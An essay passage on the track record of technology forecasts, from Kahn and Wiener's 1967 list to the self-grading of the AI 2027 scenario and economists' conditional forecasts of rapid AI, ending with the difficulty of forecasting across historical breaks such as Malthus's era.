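Technology forecasts are more relevant to a singularity, and their record is worse. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counts a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

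About 45 per cent of the 1967 forecasts were judged correct. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, so the rest did much worse than the overall average. Perhaps this is because forecasters could already see a steady trend in electronics, while hibernation research had no such trend.

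Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that for every item, some responsible person could be found who thought it very likely, and that they would agree with that person in 90 to 95 cases. They may have meant that they expected about that many to come true, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because a separate list of "less likely" innovations seems to allow probabilities as high as 83 per cent. If he is right, they were hugely overconfident. But he also notes that nobody asked other experts about the same 100 items in 1967, so we can't tell whether getting 45 per cent right was good or bad for the time.

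An older set of forecasts is more troubling for anyone interested in life after a singularity. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and specific expertise made no difference. Predictions about the effects of technology, which make up most of any forecast of the post-transition world, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

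### *AI 2027* after its first year

*AI 2027* describes the next few years step by step, with AI companies automating all their coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, the forecasters compared actual progress with the progress predicted in the scenario.

They concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, compared with the 85 per cent they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly ahead of the 18 billion they had expected. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated the lead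 among American companies at two months at most.

The figure of 65 per cent depends on how the forecasters combined their predictions. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They rejected this method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That decision is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and they were grading their own work. One of the lowest scores, for how much AI speeds up AI research, was low mainly because they revised their estimate of the starting point.

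Other short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. Respondents to a survey at the start of 2025 expected the best score on the same software test to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned. Planned Obsolescence reports a January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete, which already looked much too cautious by early March.

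If the pace stayed at 65 per cent, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected somewhat slower growth in computing and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines slightly. These revisions change only the date, and nobody can yet grade *AI 2027*'s claims about the world after superintelligence, however accurate its forecasts for the first year were.

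### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

Some recent surveys ask for conditional forecasts directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to forecast the American economy supposing that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this "rapid" scenario an average probability of 14 per cent.

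The economists' median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5 per cent a year. AI experts who answered the same question forecast 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Output doubles every 20 years at the economists' rate and every 13 at the experts' rate, both far longer than Hanson's estimate of a week or two. Most of the disagreement within the survey was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on when such AI will arrive.

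The economists were also least certain about this scenario. They expected 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025. But the 10th and 90th percentiles were 45.5 and 61 per cent, InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports. If we treat these figures as one person's credences, the chance that AI progresses rapidly and the share then falls below 45.5 per cent is 0.14 × 0.1, or about one in 70.

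AI would cause only part of the 7.6-point fall. Even in the survey's slow scenario, the share drops to 59.2 per cent, presumably because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference between the scenarios is a better estimate of the effect of rapid progress, though it too may partly reflect other things that tend to accompany it.

It is hard to know how seriously the economists took the condition. Unemployment in their rapid scenario rises only to 6 per cent, and the growth they forecast is close to that of the American boom after the Second World War. They may have good reasons for expecting so little change, such as bottlenecks, but they may also have pictured something much less drastic than machines that outperform people at most tasks, because a condition so far from experience is hard to imagine.

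Opinions about when the condition will be met are not very stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* compares two large surveys of AI researchers, held a year apart. Between the surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. One advantage of a conditional forecast is that it doesn't have to change when such dates do.

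### Forecasting across a break

Every success in this record took place in a world run by humans. In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that whenever wages rose, people would have more children until wages fell again. This fits several centuries of English farming history fairly well, and a forecaster who relied on it in 1600 or 1700 would have had a good record. But in the hundred years after Malthus wrote, England's population more than tripled and wages still rose.

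That forecaster could not have foreseen the problem from his good record. Suppose one rule works only while present conditions last and another works under any conditions, but today both are right 95 per cent of the time. After a hundred correct forecasts, the odds between the two rules have not changed, because both made those successes equally likely. So if a method has worked well for 25 years of border disputes, that is evidence that it suits our own era, but very little evidence about whether it would still work after the transition.

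We can learn more from failed forecasts. If people who claim 90 per cent confidence about technology are right less than half the time in an ordinary century, they should be much less confident about an extraordinary one. The exception would be a transition that made the world simpler, as in Bostrom's track hypothesis, where a single lasting goal replaces billions of conflicting ones.

We can't easily test which forecasting methods work across a break, because there have been only two or three, such as the beginnings of farming and of industry, and nobody wrote down probabilities beforehand. We can still ask which regularities held both before and after a break. Malthus's rule did not, but the conservation of energy did. It applied to hunters' fires and farmers' oxen long before anybody discovered it, and it still applied to steam engines.
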